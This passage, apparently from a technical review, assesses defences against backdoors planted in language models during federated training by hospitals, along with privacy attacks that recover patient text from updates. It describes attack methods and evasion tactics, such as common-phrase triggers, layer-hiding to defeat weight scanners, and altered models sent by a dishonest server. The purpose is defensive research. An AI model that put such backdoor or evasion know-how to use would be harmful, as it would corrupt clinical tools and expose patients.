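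These defences have performed worse on text models. Kim and colleagues attacked BERT with two established methods. Under clipping, a simple attack had a 50% success rate as soon as it began, and a more durable one passed 90% within a few rounds. With weak noise, both reached 100% almost immediately. Against GPT-2, attacks using rare trigger words reached 94% within 12 rounds under clipping and 90% within 17 rounds with weak noise.

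Adding more noise can stop a backdoor, but it may also make the model unusable. In one of *FedGraph*'s comparisons, differential privacy with heavy noise reduced the success rate of all five attacks to zero, but the model produced nonsense. FLAME's milder noise kept the model more usable, but the attacks succeeded 47% to 87% of the time.

The median has a mixed record. In theory, it should stop an attack that changes only a rare word's embedding, because honest updates barely change that embedding. Zhang, Chen and colleagues found that this attack had a success rate of only 13%. But its success rate was 81% in the earlier *Dim-Krum* tests, which ran for 30 rounds instead of ten and used a different mix of networks. When the trigger was a whole sentence, the success rate was at least 98% in both sets of tests.

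None of the five studies tested the trimmed mean on text. On the CIFAR-10 photographs, it almost completely stopped the single enlarged update. However, the repeated attack had a success rate of 83%, higher than the 58% with plain averaging. Dao and colleagues think the repeated updates were too similar to honest ones for the rule to remove.

### Rare words and ordinary sentences

Selection filters do better on text, but their effectiveness depends heavily on the trigger. Zhang, Su and Sun averaged results over four sets of texts and four attacks, with one malicious participant in ten. The attack success rate was 94% with plain averaging, 54% with Krum and its variants, and 18% with Dim-Krum. Accuracy on clean texts fell from 86.7% to 84.6% with Dim-Krum. Some of the 18% is probably ordinary error, since the models also misclassified about 15% of clean texts.

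Zhang, Chen and colleagues later compared the filters on BERT, using short film reviews. The table shows the attack success rates.

| Rule | Rare trigger words | Trigger sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 97% | 96% |
| Median | 79% | 92% |
| Multi-Krum | 13% | 37% |
| Dim-Krum | 48% | 46% |
| Fed-FA | 9% | 27% |

With Fed-FA, the rare-word backdoor succeeded 9% of the time, about the rate that ordinary errors would produce. Dim-Krum did worse than Multi-Krum, although it had clearly done better on smaller networks. A filter's results on an old, small model therefore don't reliably predict its results on a newer one.

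Kim and colleagues' comparison shows the same weakness more clearly. Multi-Krum and FLAME kept the success rates of both established attacks on BERT below 10%. On GPT-2, they reduced the success rate of attacks with rare trigger words to 0%. But when the trigger consisted of whole sentences, the success rate reached 70% in fewer than ten rounds against either filter. Although these sentences contained profanity and hate speech, their words were common enough for the malicious updates to resemble honest ones.

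A third attack on BERT used natural paraphrases as its trigger. Multi-Krum and FLAME kept its success rate below 50%, which Kim and colleagues count as a successful defence because the task has only two labels. That standard is too generous, because a good classifier should mislabel far fewer than half of the paraphrased reviews. A rate of 40% could still mean that the model had partly learned the backdoor.

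The weak results for trigger sentences matter more to hospitals than the good results for rare words, because an attacker there could use a phrase that doctors already write.

Computing time matters less to hospitals than Kim and colleagues suggest. For a GPT-2 model with 355 million parameters, combining the updates in each round took 4 seconds with clipping or noise, 27 seconds with a selection filter and 63 seconds with FLAME. Over 20 rounds, FLAME would take about 21 minutes, while federated training in Taiwan took about a week.

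### One attacker or several

Most filters become less effective as the number of attackers grows. When malicious participants increased from one to four out of ten, the average attack success rate rose from 18% to 24%, 36% and then 54% against Dim-Krum, and from 54% to 96% against Krum.

*FedGraph* reports its best results when four of ten participants are attackers. In one test, the backdoor made a Llama model answer ordinary requests with abuse. The attack succeeded 44% to 92% of the time with plain averaging, depending on the type of trigger, and never with FedGraph. The filter caught 95.5% of malicious updates and wrongly excluded 2.3% of honest ones.

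In the same test, FLAME caught only 8% to 31% of malicious updates, depending on the trigger, and excluded 40% to 61% of honest ones. On average, that would leave about three honest participants and three malicious ones. The attackers' share would rise from 40% to about half, so using FLAME could do more harm than using no filter.

With only one attacker, FedGraph caught 30% to 40% of the malicious updates and excluded 8% to 14% of honest ones. The backdoor almost never worked, but this is weak evidence that the filter works, because three of the five attacks also failed with plain averaging and the most successful reached only 37%. In the *Dim-Krum* tests, by contrast, the success rate was 94% with one malicious participant in ten. FedGraph still needs to be tested against a single attacker whose backdoor works when there is no filter.

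FedGraph also failed in one case with three attackers, where the trigger was a phrase stating the year. It caught 17% of the malicious updates, and the attack succeeded 34% of the time, slightly more often than with plain averaging.

*FedGraph* reports that it consistently reduces attack success rates to below 10%, but on film reviews the rates were between 29% and 50%. The models gave the attacker's label about as often without the trigger as with it, so the backdoor probably had little effect. A more serious problem is that the models may not have worked well. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next word or word fragment, and a working model of this size normally scores in the single or low double digits on ordinary text. The model trained with FedGraph scored 353, and the one trained with plain averaging scored over 250,000.

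### What site differences do to the filters

Most of these filters assume that honest updates resemble one another. Zhang, Su and Sun tested this assumption by dividing the texts unevenly among participants. The attack success rate against Dim-Krum rose from 18% to 57%, and clean accuracy fell to 78%, compared with 85% for plain averaging. Zhang, Chen and colleagues also found that Fed-FA was weaker on uneven data, a limitation they say it shares with other methods.

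FedGraph performed better. When participants had the most uneven mixes of short and long texts, it still caught 85% of malicious updates on average and excluded 5% of honest ones. But for the trigger that stated the year, it caught only 56% of malicious updates and excluded 15% of honest ones. Differences in text length are also a weak substitute for the differences between hospitals, because a cardiology clinic and a cancer centre may write notes of the same length about different diseases.

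Dao and colleagues provide the best measurement of how much filters harm honest participants. They used images of letters and digits handwritten by 3,550 people and treated each writer as a participant, so the differences between participants were real. Without an attacker, accuracy was 75% with plain averaging, 73% with clipping, 71% with the trimmed mean, 68% with Krum and 54% with the median. FLAME excluded 39% of honest updates on average.

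This test used handwriting rather than clinical text, and hospitals have far more data than a single writer. But a consortium can easily repeat the test by training once with the filter and once without it, using only data it trusts, and comparing the results at each hospital.

### Attackers who know the filter

A dishonest member would probably know which filter the consortium uses, because the hospitals would have agreed on it. Tests in which the attacker does not know the filter, such as those in *BackFed*, may therefore make it look safer than it is.

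Zhang, Su and Sun tried several ways of making malicious updates harder to spot. In some tests, the attacker left the trigger word's embedding unchanged. In others, it kept its update close to an honest one or limited how much any parameter could change. The success rate against Dim-Krum stayed between 13% and 18%, about the same as for ordinary trigger-word attacks. But they did not try these methods with a trigger sentence, which had been the hardest attack to stop.

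Zhang, Chen and colleagues tested Fed-FA against an attack that penalised the attacker's model for moving away from the shared one, and against a version whose penalty used Fed-FA's own weights. Fed-FA withstood both, at least on small networks with one attacker. A mild penalty left the malicious updates easy to detect, while a strong one prevented the model from learning the backdoor.

*FedGraph* argues that evading its filter would undermine the attack, but does not test this. Attackers could avoid detection by compromising fewer participants or poisoning fewer examples, but both changes made the backdoor weaker. Doubling the size of the updates to compensate made the shared model repeat meaningless text. The argument leaves out a more obvious response. Colluding hospitals could try to make their updates differ, since the filter looks for similar ones. Without a test, nobody knows how well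 this would work.

### A simulation with five hospitals

*Adversarial Robustness and Privacy Preservation in Federated Learning for Healthcare Applications* (2026) seems closer to clinical use. It compares plain averaging, Krum, the trimmed mean and FLAME on a simulated network of five hospitals with 57,918 patient records. FLAME performed best, with attack success rates below 8%.

This result is weak evidence for hospitals that train text models. The paper is on Zenodo, a repository that does not review what it publishes. The models predicted disease from electronic health records, but the description does not indicate that these were written notes, and they may have been tables of diagnoses and laboratory values. Most importantly, the 8% figure applies to wrong labels and manipulated updates. The simulation also included backdoors, but the abstract gives no success rate for them, so the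 figure does not show that FLAME stops backdoors in clinical text.

### Comparison of the filters

The last column covers only the experiments described in this section. Every method except clipping and noise also needs an honest majority.

| Method | What the server needs | What it stopped | What it missed | Tried on medical text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norm clipping | The size of each update and a suitable limit | A single enlarged update, on images | Repeated attacks on BERT and GPT-2 | No |
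| Added noise | A suitable noise level | All five attacks when heavy, but the model became useless | Attacks on BERT and GPT-2 when light | No |
| Median | Every update | A rare-word embedding attack, in one of two sets of tests | Trigger sentences | No |
| Trimmed mean | Every update and the number of values to drop | A single enlarged update, on images | Repeated attacks, on images | No; patient records of unstated type |
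| Krum and Multi-Krum | Every update, an estimate of $f$ and at least $2f+3$ hospitals | Rare trigger words in BERT and GPT-2 (Multi-Krum) | Trigger sentences in GPT-2 | No; patient records of unstated type (Krum) |
| FLAME | Every update and a majority that points the same way | Rare trigger words in GPT-2 | Trigger sentences in GPT-2; four attackers in ten | No; patient records of unstated type |
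| Dim-Krum | Every update and similar data at each site | Most attacks on small networks | About half of attacks on BERT; most attacks on uneven data | No |
| Fed-FA | Every update, a few unlabelled texts and similar data at each site | Rare trigger words in BERT | About a quarter of trigger-sentence attacks on BERT | No |
| FedGraph | Every update and attackers whose updates resemble one another | Most attacks by four participants in ten | Most updates from a single attacker; one attack by three participants | No |

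## Keeping updates private while still checking them

Most filters on the coordinating server have to inspect each hospital's update, but an update can reveal the patient text used to compute it. *Privacy-Preserving and Verifiable Approximate Distributed Coded Computing* (2026) points out that researchers typically design such filters without considering privacy. A consortium must therefore either hide its updates and lose most of these filters, or trust whoever runs the server with patient information. Abtahi and colleagues also argue that privacy law can make poisoning harder to detect.

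### How much patient text an update reveals

Gradient inversion searches for the text that would have produced an observed gradient. *Position-Enhanced Gradient Attack (PEGA) on Medical Language Models* (2025) tested it on clinical notes from MIMIC-III. Earlier attacks had worked less well on such notes because of their specialised vocabulary and irregular format. PEGA searches for the words and their positions at the same time. It did significantly better than two established attacks, TAG and LAMP, especially at recovering information that identifies patients. The result shows that clinical notes are vulnerable, but the abstract gives no recovery rate, so it is unclear how much of a note an attacker could reconstruct.

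*Privacy Leakage in Federated Learning in Radiology Reports* (Parampottupadam, Martínez and colleagues, 2026) measures how much text a dishonest server can recover from radiology reports and discharge summaries. Six simulated hospitals trained a small model with 13.4 million parameters, and the server recovered 31% to 44% of the text passages exactly. Each passage was 32 tokens long, so a whole report contained several.

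The server in this attack adds a small layer to the model before sending it out. If a layer computes $y = Wx + b$, the gradients for row $i$ are

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial W_i} = g_i\,x^{\top}, \qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial b_i} = g_i.$$

Dividing the first by the second gives $x$, which here is the embedding of a word in the hospital's text. The added layer keeps different words mostly separate in the update.

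Parampottupadam and colleagues treat their rates as an upper limit, because they assumed nobody used any defence. The extra layer made the model 1.4% larger, so a hospital that counted parameters would notice it. The training batches also held at most 256 short passages, far less text than goes into a real hospital's update.

Sending only LoRA adapters may not protect patients either. *ReCIT* (2025) presents an attack that reconstructs private text, including personal details, from the gradients of parameter-efficient fine-tuning, the family of methods to which LoRA belongs. *Recovering Private Text in Federated Learning of Language Models* (2022) found that freezing the word embeddings stopped its own attack, with little loss of performance when training started from a pretrained model. But freezing them would not hide the traces of participants' vocabulary that Zhu and colleagues' dishonest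 server found in an attention layer.

### Secure aggregation

Secure aggregation shows the server only the sum of the updates by adding random numbers that cancel out. In a simple version, each pair of hospitals agrees on a secret random number, called a mask, which one hospital adds to its update and the other subtracts. The example below shows one parameter at three hospitals, with masks of 5.30 for A and B, −2.10 for A and C, and 7.70 for B and C.

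| Hospital | True change | Masks | Number sent to the server |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | +5.30 − 2.10 | 3.30 |
| B | 0.04 | −5.30 + 7.70 | 2.44 |
| C | −0.02 | +2.10 − 7.70 | −5.62 |
| Sum | 0.12 | 0 | 0.12 |

Real systems mask every parameter, using whole numbers that wrap around at a fixed limit so that a masked value looks completely random. They also need a way to remove leftover masks when a hospital drops out. For a weighted average, each hospital multiplies its update by its record count before masking it, so the server cannot check that the hospital used its agreed weight.

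The server can still add noise to the combined model and test it, and hospitals can still screen their own records. But the server can no longer clip individual updates, take their median or trimmed mean, or run Krum, FLAME, Dim-Krum, Fed-FA or FedGraph. In the earlier example with eight hospitals, it would receive only the total of 15.0 and could not tell that one hospital had sent 8.0. Fed-MedLoRA+ could not calculate its adaptive weights, because it needs to measure the loss of each hospital's model separately.

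Secure aggregation also leaves some information exposed to the other hospitals. Each hospital receives the combined model and can subtract its own contribution. In a consortium of three, hospital B learns the sum of the changes from A and C, while in a consortium of two, each hospital would learn the other's change exactly.

In *Stealing Exact Training Data from Other Clients during Federated Learning*, Shrikanth, Dambalkar and colleagues (2026) reconstructed other participants' text from this remainder alone. The method identifies a few sentences, subtracts their effect and searches again. In one test with film reviews, it recovered 100 of 128 sentences word for word. Clipping made no difference, but every level of gradient noise tested reduced exact recovery to zero.

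The method also recovered medical text from PubMed, but hospital notes would be a harder target. The 128 film-review sentences had at most 16 tokens each, and both recovery and precision fell for 96-token passages. Recovery approached zero when an update combined too much text for the model's size. The full attack works only on models with a particular internal layout, such as Pythia and GPT-J, although a weaker version works on others.

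A dishonest server can defeat secure aggregation without breaking the cryptography. *MedLeak* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) simulated five participants and had the server send them altered models. The target's model leaked its training text through its update, while the other models were designed to produce updates of zero, so the sum was the target's update alone. The server recovered 76% to 97% of the medical abstracts in batches of 20 to 100, with at most about 0.5% of the words wrong in the recovered texts.

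Shi and colleagues recommend that hospitals check the model they receive, but warn that an altered model is hard to recognise in the first round, when its parameters may still be random. Comparing cryptographic fingerprints works even then, because every hospital should hold the same file. If the server sent every hospital the same altered model, the fingerprints would match, so the hospitals must also compare the model's structure with the one they agreed on.

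### Differential privacy for records and for hospitals

Noise stopped the attack by Shrikanth and colleagues, and differential privacy provides a way to state how much protection noise gives. Yordanov (2025), in *Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning With Backdoor Resilience*, a bachelor's thesis, sets out the standard definition. A randomised training method $M$ is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if, for any two datasets $D_1$ and $D_2$ that differ in one element and any set $S$ of possible results,

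$$\Pr[M(D_1) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D_2) \in S] + \delta.$$

The element can be one record or everything that one hospital holds. A small $\varepsilon$ forces the two probabilities to be close, and $\delta$ allows a small exception. If $\varepsilon$ is 1 and $\delta$ is 0, a result that had a 1% chance without the element has at most about a 2.7% chance with it.

Protection for single records weakens when it is extended to several records. For $k$ records, the limit becomes $e^{k\varepsilon}$. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.1 for each note, the limit is about 1.1 for one note and $e^{3}$, or about 20, for a patient with 30 notes. For 250 poisoned notes, the limit is $e^{25}$, or about 72 billion, so it rules out nothing. The noise might still disrupt a backdoor in practice, but the guarantee does not cover a hospital-wide attack. A dishonest hospital could also leave out the noise it was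 supposed to add during its own training.

Protection for whole hospitals would limit a backdoor directly, provided that the server clips the updates and adds the noise as agreed. If the honest hospitals would produce a backdoored model with a probability of 0.1%, one dishonest hospital could raise this to at most about 0.27% with an $\varepsilon$ of 1, again ignoring $\delta$. The difficulty is the amount of noise. For $K$ equally weighted hospitals with updates clipped to size $C$, a standard formula for one round gives noise on each parameter with a standard deviation of

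$$\sigma = \frac{C}{K}\cdot\frac{\sqrt{2\ln(1.25/\delta)}}{\varepsilon}.$$

With eight hospitals, an $\varepsilon$ close to 1 and a $\delta$ of $10^{-5}$, the noise on each parameter is about $0.61C$. The limit $C$ applies to the whole update, so in a Fed-MedLoRA adapter with 42 million parameters, an update of the maximum size would change each parameter by only about $C/6{,}500$ if spread evenly. The noise would be roughly 3,900 times larger than that change, and the model could not learn. A thousand hospitals would need 125 times less noise, so this form of protection suits large groups much better than small consortia.

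A literature search found no measurement of how much differential privacy reduces accuracy on clinical notes. In the closest medical result, from Zhu and colleagues' question-answering model, even light noise halved the score for ordinary answers.

*PVBRF-ID* (2026) gives more detailed figures, but for a system that detects intrusions in oilfield computer networks. Neither clipping nor noise alone had any effect on a plain backdoor. The table shows the results of using both with a limit on the size of the combined update. F1 measures performance on ordinary traffic.

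| Noise level | $\varepsilon$ over 30 rounds | Attack success rate | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None of the three measures | No guarantee | 100% | 0.708 |
| 0.5 | 112.6 | 41% | 0.689 |
| 1 | 41.3 | 15% | 0.680 |
| 2 | 16.9 | 9% | 0.615 |

The middle setting removed most of the backdoor's effect and lowered F1 by 0.028. But even the lowest $\varepsilon$ allows the probability of an outcome to grow by a factor of about 22 million, so *PVBRF-ID* describes the noise as a practical defence against backdoors, not as differential privacy. A consortium should report separately how well the noise works against backdoors and how well it protects patients' privacy.

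### Running a filter inside multi-party computation

Multi-party computation lets several organisations calculate a result together without any of them seeing the inputs. A hospital could split a change of 0.10 into random shares of 0.73 and −0.63 and send one to each of two computing parties. Neither share reveals the change. Each party can add shares on its own, but the parties must exchange messages to multiply hidden numbers, so complicated filters need a lot of communication.

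Yordanov built two versions of FLAME, the filter that combines clustering, clipping and noise. The private version hides all intermediate results. The "leaky" version reveals the size of each update and the cosine distance between every pair, so that the parties can do part of the computation openly. He compared both with AlphaFL, an existing multi-party system that combines updates without clustering. The table shows the time and total data for one aggregation.

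| Hospitals | Parameters | AlphaFL | Leaky FLAME | Private FLAME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 274,442 | 3.6 s, 44 MB | 14.3 s, 182 MB | 14.7 s, 226 MB |
| 10 | 100,000 | 2.2 s, 38 MB | 6.0 s, 347 MB | 6.4 s, 385 MB |
| 10 | 300,000 | 6.7 s, 113 MB | 18.5 s, 1,041 MB | 19.4 s, 1,150 MB |

Comparing every pair of updates takes up most of the running time and data transfer, which grow with the square of the number of hospitals. With 50 hospitals and 100,000 parameters, the private version took 55 seconds and sent 8.3 GB. The leaky version saves little because it still calculates the same distances from hidden updates.

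Revealing the sizes and distances together also lets the server work out which hospitals have similar data and which are outliers. If the server colludes with one hospital, it can compare every other update with one whose contents it knows. Yordanov concludes that the small saving does not justify this leak, which seems right for patient data.

The tests used far smaller models than hospitals would. A Fed-MedLoRA adapter has about 140 times as many parameters as the model in the last row. If time and traffic grew in proportion, private FLAME with ten hospitals would take about 45 minutes and send 161 GB per round. Twenty rounds would take 15 hours and send 3.2 TB. The time might be acceptable in a week-long project, but the traffic would cancel much of the benefit of LoRA. Yordanov also ran everything on one computer with a simulated delay of one millisecond, and longer delays between cities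 would slow the exchange.

Comparing only selected layers, as Yordanov suggests, would require less computation. But an attacker who knew which layers the filter compared could put the backdoor in other layers, and the SDBA attack already changes only selected layers.

The hospitals have to trust that at least one computing party is honest and will not pool its shares with the others. Two parties run by the same company would offer little protection. The hospitals also still depend on the filter. FLAME missed trigger sentences in GPT-2 even with access to every update, and hiding the updates does not correct that. Yordanov replaced FLAME's clustering method and noise generator with simpler ones and measured only the overhead, so FLAME's earlier results against backdoors may not apply to this version.

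Hidden filtering creates another problem for specialist hospitals. Because nobody can see which update the filter excluded or why, staff cannot ask the hospital for an explanation. A consortium could have the computation reveal how often it excluded each hospital over the whole project, though this would reduce privacy somewhat.

### Trusted hardware, size proofs and separate checkers

Trusted hardware avoids most of the overhead of multi-party computation. A protected area of a processor receives the encrypted updates, runs the filter and releases only the result. The processor can also sign a statement identifying the program it is running, which the hospitals check before sending anything. Yordanov's survey of earlier systems describes them as nearly as fast as ordinary computing, which would make even the more demanding filters practical. But the hospitals must trust the chip's maker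 and the program, and a flaw in the chip or the program could expose all the updates at once.

A size proof is a cryptographic proof that a hidden update does not exceed an agreed limit. In RoFL, a system Yordanov describes, the server checks such a proof for every masked update before it learns the sum. The server can therefore enforce the limit under secure aggregation, even if a dishonest hospital skips the clipping step. Hospitals can keep their separate updates hidden from the server, but they must still trust one another not to send a backdoor that fits within the limit.

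In the *PVBRF-ID* tests, a plain backdoor succeeded 100% of the time when the system checked only the size of updates. Even a backdoor update enlarged three times passed a loose size limit and succeeded about 90% of the time. Tighter clipping reduced the enlarged attack's success rate to 5% but did not affect the plain one. The trimmed mean reduced the plain attack's success rate to 5%, but it needs the separate values, so hiding the updates would prevent that system from using an effective defence.

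A consortium could also have a separate organisation run the filter. This checker would receive the individual updates and tell the coordinating server which hospitals to include. The accepted hospitals would then send masked updates to the server, which would learn only their sum. A dishonest hospital might show the checker a harmless update and send the server a different one, so the hospitals would also have to prove that the two match.

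This arrangement lets any filter run at nearly its normal speed. But the hospitals must trust the checker with information that may reveal patient text, and trust it not to collude with the server. They might accept a hospital regulator or a university in this role, but not a commercial server operator.

### A server that changes the final model

Secure aggregation did not stop the dishonest server in Zhu and colleagues' work from altering the model after training. Differential privacy and size proofs would not prevent this either, because they limit only what hospitals contribute. A separate checker helps only if it also examines the released model. Multi-party computation can help if the hospitals assemble the final model themselves from the computing parties' shares. Trusted hardware can help if it signs the model before releasing it.

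Hospitals can also make the final aggregation reproducible, so that anyone who repeats the calculation gets exactly the same model. Secure aggregation is compatible with this. In the example with three hospitals, anyone can add 3.30, 2.44 and −5.62 and get 0.12 without learning that hospital A's change was 0.10. A consortium could use the following procedure:

1. Before each round, the hospitals compare fingerprints of the model they have received.
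2. Each hospital signs its masked update and sends it to the server and to the other hospitals.
3. At least one hospital or outside auditor adds the masked updates and recomputes the new model.
4. After the last round, each hospital signs the fingerprint of the final model if it matches the recomputed one.
5. Clinical systems load only a model that carries the agreed signatures.

If the server fine-tuned the model after the last round, the fingerprint would change and the clinical systems would reject the file. Checking only the last round would not be enough, because the server could make its change in an earlier round and then combine the last updates correctly. Yordanov mentions the e-SeaFL system, which attaches a proof to the sum and could spare the hospitals from exchanging all the masked updates.

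The calculation has to give exactly the same result each time. Computers round decimal numbers, so adding them in a different order can change the last digits and therefore the fingerprint. Whole-number arithmetic avoids this. If the consortium compresses or adjusts the model after training, it must make that step reproducible too.

Noise is harder to check, because anyone who can reproduce it can also subtract it and undo the privacy protection. The noise would have to come from multi-party computation or trusted hardware. Filters that need individual updates are similarly hard to check, because whoever repeats the filtering must also see those updates.

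A matching fingerprint proves only that the server combined the updates correctly. If a hospital's update contained a backdoor, the correct sum would contain it too. The check also does not protect hospitals that use the model through the server operator's online service, because they cannot tell which model is running or whether the operator has added hidden instructions.

### Choosing by the least trusted party

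| Least trusted party | Suitable arrangement | Whom the hospitals must still trust | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A server that might read patient text | Secure aggregation, with checks on the model each hospital receives | One another, not to send backdoors or collude with the server | Most filters on updates stop working |
| A server that might alter the model | Reproducible, signed aggregation, with the model running on the hospitals' own machines | Whoever recomputes the result | A hospital's backdoor passes the check |
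| A hospital that might plant a backdoor | Filters on separate updates, run by the server or a separate checker | Whoever sees the updates | Filters miss some attacks, especially those with trigger sentences |
| A hospital that might read others' patient text | Noise added before the combined model goes out | Whoever adds the noise | A strong guarantee is impractical in a small consortium |
| Both the server and a hospital | A filter inside multi-party computation, followed by signed release of the model | At least one of the computing parties | Heavy data traffic, and the filter's own errors remain |
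| The supplier of the starting model | None of these methods; checks on the supplier and tests before training | Whoever tests the model | A test may not include the trigger |

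## Testing the finished model for hidden triggers

A backdoor may get past every check during training. Before clinical use, testers can still run notes through the finished model, compare it with models trained on other combinations of hospitals, search for triggers, or inspect its parameters and internal activity. Filters can also screen notes once the model is in use.

### What random testing can rule out

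Suppose a consortium tests its model on 3,000 random notes and finds no failures. If the true failure rate is $p$, the chance of this result is $(1-p)^{3000}$, which falls to 5% when $p$ is about 0.1%. The consortium can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 0.1%, but only for notes like those it tested.

A backdoor can easily stay below that limit. If its trigger appears in one note in 10,000, a backdoor that always works adds only 0.01 percentage points to the failure rate.

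Trying every trigger is impractical. A vocabulary of 30,000 tokens allows 900 million ordered two-token triggers, and testing each one once at 100 notes per second would take 104 days. Three-token triggers would take more than 8,000 years. Even that search would miss some backdoors, because a trigger can also be a topic, a sentence structure or several separate phrases that must appear together (*Lethe*, 2025).

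Testers can do better by choosing likely phrases. *ConfGuard* (2025) describes attacks that use common words, so that ordinary users set off the backdoor without knowing it. A hospital could collect 20,000 phrases from its templates and notes, then insert each into 20 test notes. At the same speed, those 400,000 tests would take 67 minutes.

The phrase need not match the trigger exactly. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) found that parts of a trigger often worked too. In the smallest model they tested, a single token from the trigger set off the backdoor about half the time. Other models were less sensitive, and an attacker could train a model to ignore inexact matches.

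### Comparing models with and without each hospital

A backdoor planted by one hospital should disappear if the consortium trains the model without that hospital. Eight hospitals can train eight extra models, leaving out a different hospital each time, and run them all on the same archived notes. If one hospital has taught the shared model to omit pulmonary embolism when a trigger appears, only the model trained without that hospital would still list the diagnosis on notes with the trigger. Testers look for disagreements between the models, so the notes need no labels, but some must contain the trigger.

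The main drawback is training time. Eight extra models would take about eight weeks at the Taiwanese project's speed of about a week per run, although LoRA should shorten this. If two hospitals colluded, the backdoor could survive in every model, and testing for this by leaving out each possible pair would take another 28 runs. A backdoor in the starting model would remain whichever hospitals took part. The extra models also weaken privacy, because the difference between the full model and a model trained without one hospital reflects that hospital's notes.

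Models trained by single hospitals are cheaper, and one hospital's model cannot contain a backdoor that another hospital planted. But even models without backdoors can disagree a lot, as they did in Taiwan. Testers should therefore look for phrases that make disagreement much more common, rather than investigate every disagreement.

Comparing parameters avoids the need for notes that contain the trigger. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, measures how strongly the difference between a suspect model and a trusted one acts on each token:

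$$\sigma(k) = \lVert \Delta W\,x_k \rVert, \qquad z(k) = \frac{\sigma(k)-\mu(k)}{s(k)}$$

Here $\Delta W$ is the difference in one weight matrix, and $x_k$ is the internal representation of token $k$ when it reaches that matrix. The mean $\mu(k)$ and standard deviation $s(k)$ come from comparing clean models with one another. Correcting the scores with these values is essential because fine-tuning tends to affect the same tokens even in unrelated clean models, whose uncorrected scores had a correlation of 0.78.

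The method needs the original model, a trusted fine-tuned model and about five other clean models. In tests on two small language models, the highest-ranked candidate was part of the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors. But an attacker who kept the backdoor out of the scanned layers and disguised those layers avoided detection in all 16 models tested, and the attack success rate stayed at 100% in eight of them. An attacker who trained against the method's score also avoided detection without weakening the backdoor.

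In a consortium with one dishonest hospital, most single-hospital models would be clean and could serve as the comparison group. This approach is untested, and nobody would know which models were clean. Legitimate differences between hospitals would also increase $s(k)$ and could hide a trigger. Khilar's models had fewer than 500 million parameters and answered questions about capital cities, a much simpler task than reading clinical notes.

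### Searching for an unknown trigger

In trigger inversion, the tester chooses an output, such as a prediction that the patient will survive, and searches for a short text that produces it when added to many notes. This usually requires the model's parameters and some clean notes.

*Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (2025) explains that searching for a trigger is harder in text than in images because there are too many word combinations to try and some words legitimately affect the answer. In a mortality model, for example, "palliative" should raise the predicted risk. The search has to exclude such words, but an attacker could use one of them as the trigger.

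*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of TrojAI, a US intelligence research programme that ran competitions to find backdoors. The AUC scores in the table measure how well detectors from the teams that used trigger inversion separated backdoored models from clean ones.

| Task and year | Models in the test set | Highest AUC | Lowest AUC |
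|---|---|---|---|
| Positive or negative text, April 2021 | 480 | 0.94 | 0.79 |
| Named entity recognition, 2021 | 384 | 0.92 | 0.83 |
| Question answering, 2021 | 360 | 0.92 | 0.84 |
| Summarising, 2022 | 420 | 0.92 | 0.75 |
| Large language models, 2024 | 12 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The result for named entity recognition is encouraging because hospitals use models for that task. The perfect score for large language models is less convincing because the test set had only 12 models. Reese and colleagues themselves consider traditional detection computationally infeasible for today's largest models.

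Researchers have found that models can learn accidental shortcuts that behave like backdoors. Finding a trigger that forces a particular output therefore does not prove sabotage, although a hospital would need to fix the fault either way.

Other results are less favourable. In an earlier public competition that Khilar cites, searches recovered only about 16% of triggers, roughly the same as guessing random sentences. *CSO-LLM* (2026) found that several established methods recovered a one-token trigger in some models and datasets but not in others. The gap between these methods and the paper's own was widest when the trigger was a three-token phrase.

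Bullwinkel and colleagues reduce the search by using the tendency of language models to memorise poisoned examples. Their scanner works in four steps:

1. It makes the model generate text that may repeat parts of its training data.
2. It looks for fragments that keep recurring in that text.
3. It ranks the fragments by their effect on the model's attention and output probabilities.
4. It adds the ten best candidates to ordinary prompts and checks whether the answers change sharply.

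The scanner needs the model's parameters, but it doesn't need a clean model for comparison or any knowledge of the trigger or its effect. It detected 36 of 41 models with a backdoor that produced a fixed hostile message and 5 of 6 with a backdoor that produced insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so few tested, the true false alarm rate could be as high as 21%. The 41 models had all learned the same hostile response, so the detection rate may not apply to other backdoors.

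The scanner usually failed because the trigger did not appear among the recurring fragments or the ten best candidates. It also had a separate test for each kind of harmful output, so a hospital would have to design one for omitted diagnoses. The first step could expose patient text, so the scan should run inside the hospitals' protected systems.

Bullwinkel and colleagues also tested BAIT, an inversion method that had achieved a perfect score in TrojAI. BAIT detected 92% of their backdoored Phi-4-mini models and 77% of their Llama-3.1-8B models, but only 43% of those based on a smaller Qwen model. Their own scanner detected 100%, 83% and 67% respectively. The comparison comes from the developers of a competing method, but it suggests a high TrojAI score may not carry over to other models.

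### Checking LoRA adapters

An adapter's small size makes its parameters easier to inspect. In *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026) calculate five statistics for each of four attention matrices. One statistic measures how much of the adapter's change lies in its strongest direction, because a simple backdoor may concentrate the change there.

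For each of three model families, the method correctly classified 50 clean and 50 poisoned adapters. But it first needed 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters as labelled examples, and the poisoned adapters in the test used the same two kinds of trigger as those examples. The researchers also assumed that the attacker would not try to evade detection. Averaging could change the statistics the method relies on, so a consortium would have to build a similar collection from federated adapters.

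*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (Lelle, 2026) compares checks on adapter weights with behavioural tests that add many different phrases to ordinary inputs. On a model with 1.5 billion parameters, both approaches could separate clean adapters from poisoned ones perfectly. On a model with 7 billion parameters, the AUC of the weight check fell to 0.65, not much better than guessing. At that size, differences between ordinary training runs were larger than the effect of the poison.

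The behavioural test transferred better to the larger model, but its accuracy depended on the choice of phrases. Its AUC was 1.00 when some phrases resembled the trigger. When none did, its AUC was about 0.92, and it found 83% to 87% of poisoned adapters without a false alarm. One of its two measures failed completely on a trigger made of ordinary words, the kind hospitals should worry about most.

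Some scanners cannot confirm that a model is clean. In *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*, Tanveer (2026) tested one that labelled four of five backdoored models as backdoored and rated the fifth as suspicious, the same rating it gave all 17 clean models.

### Inspecting internal activations

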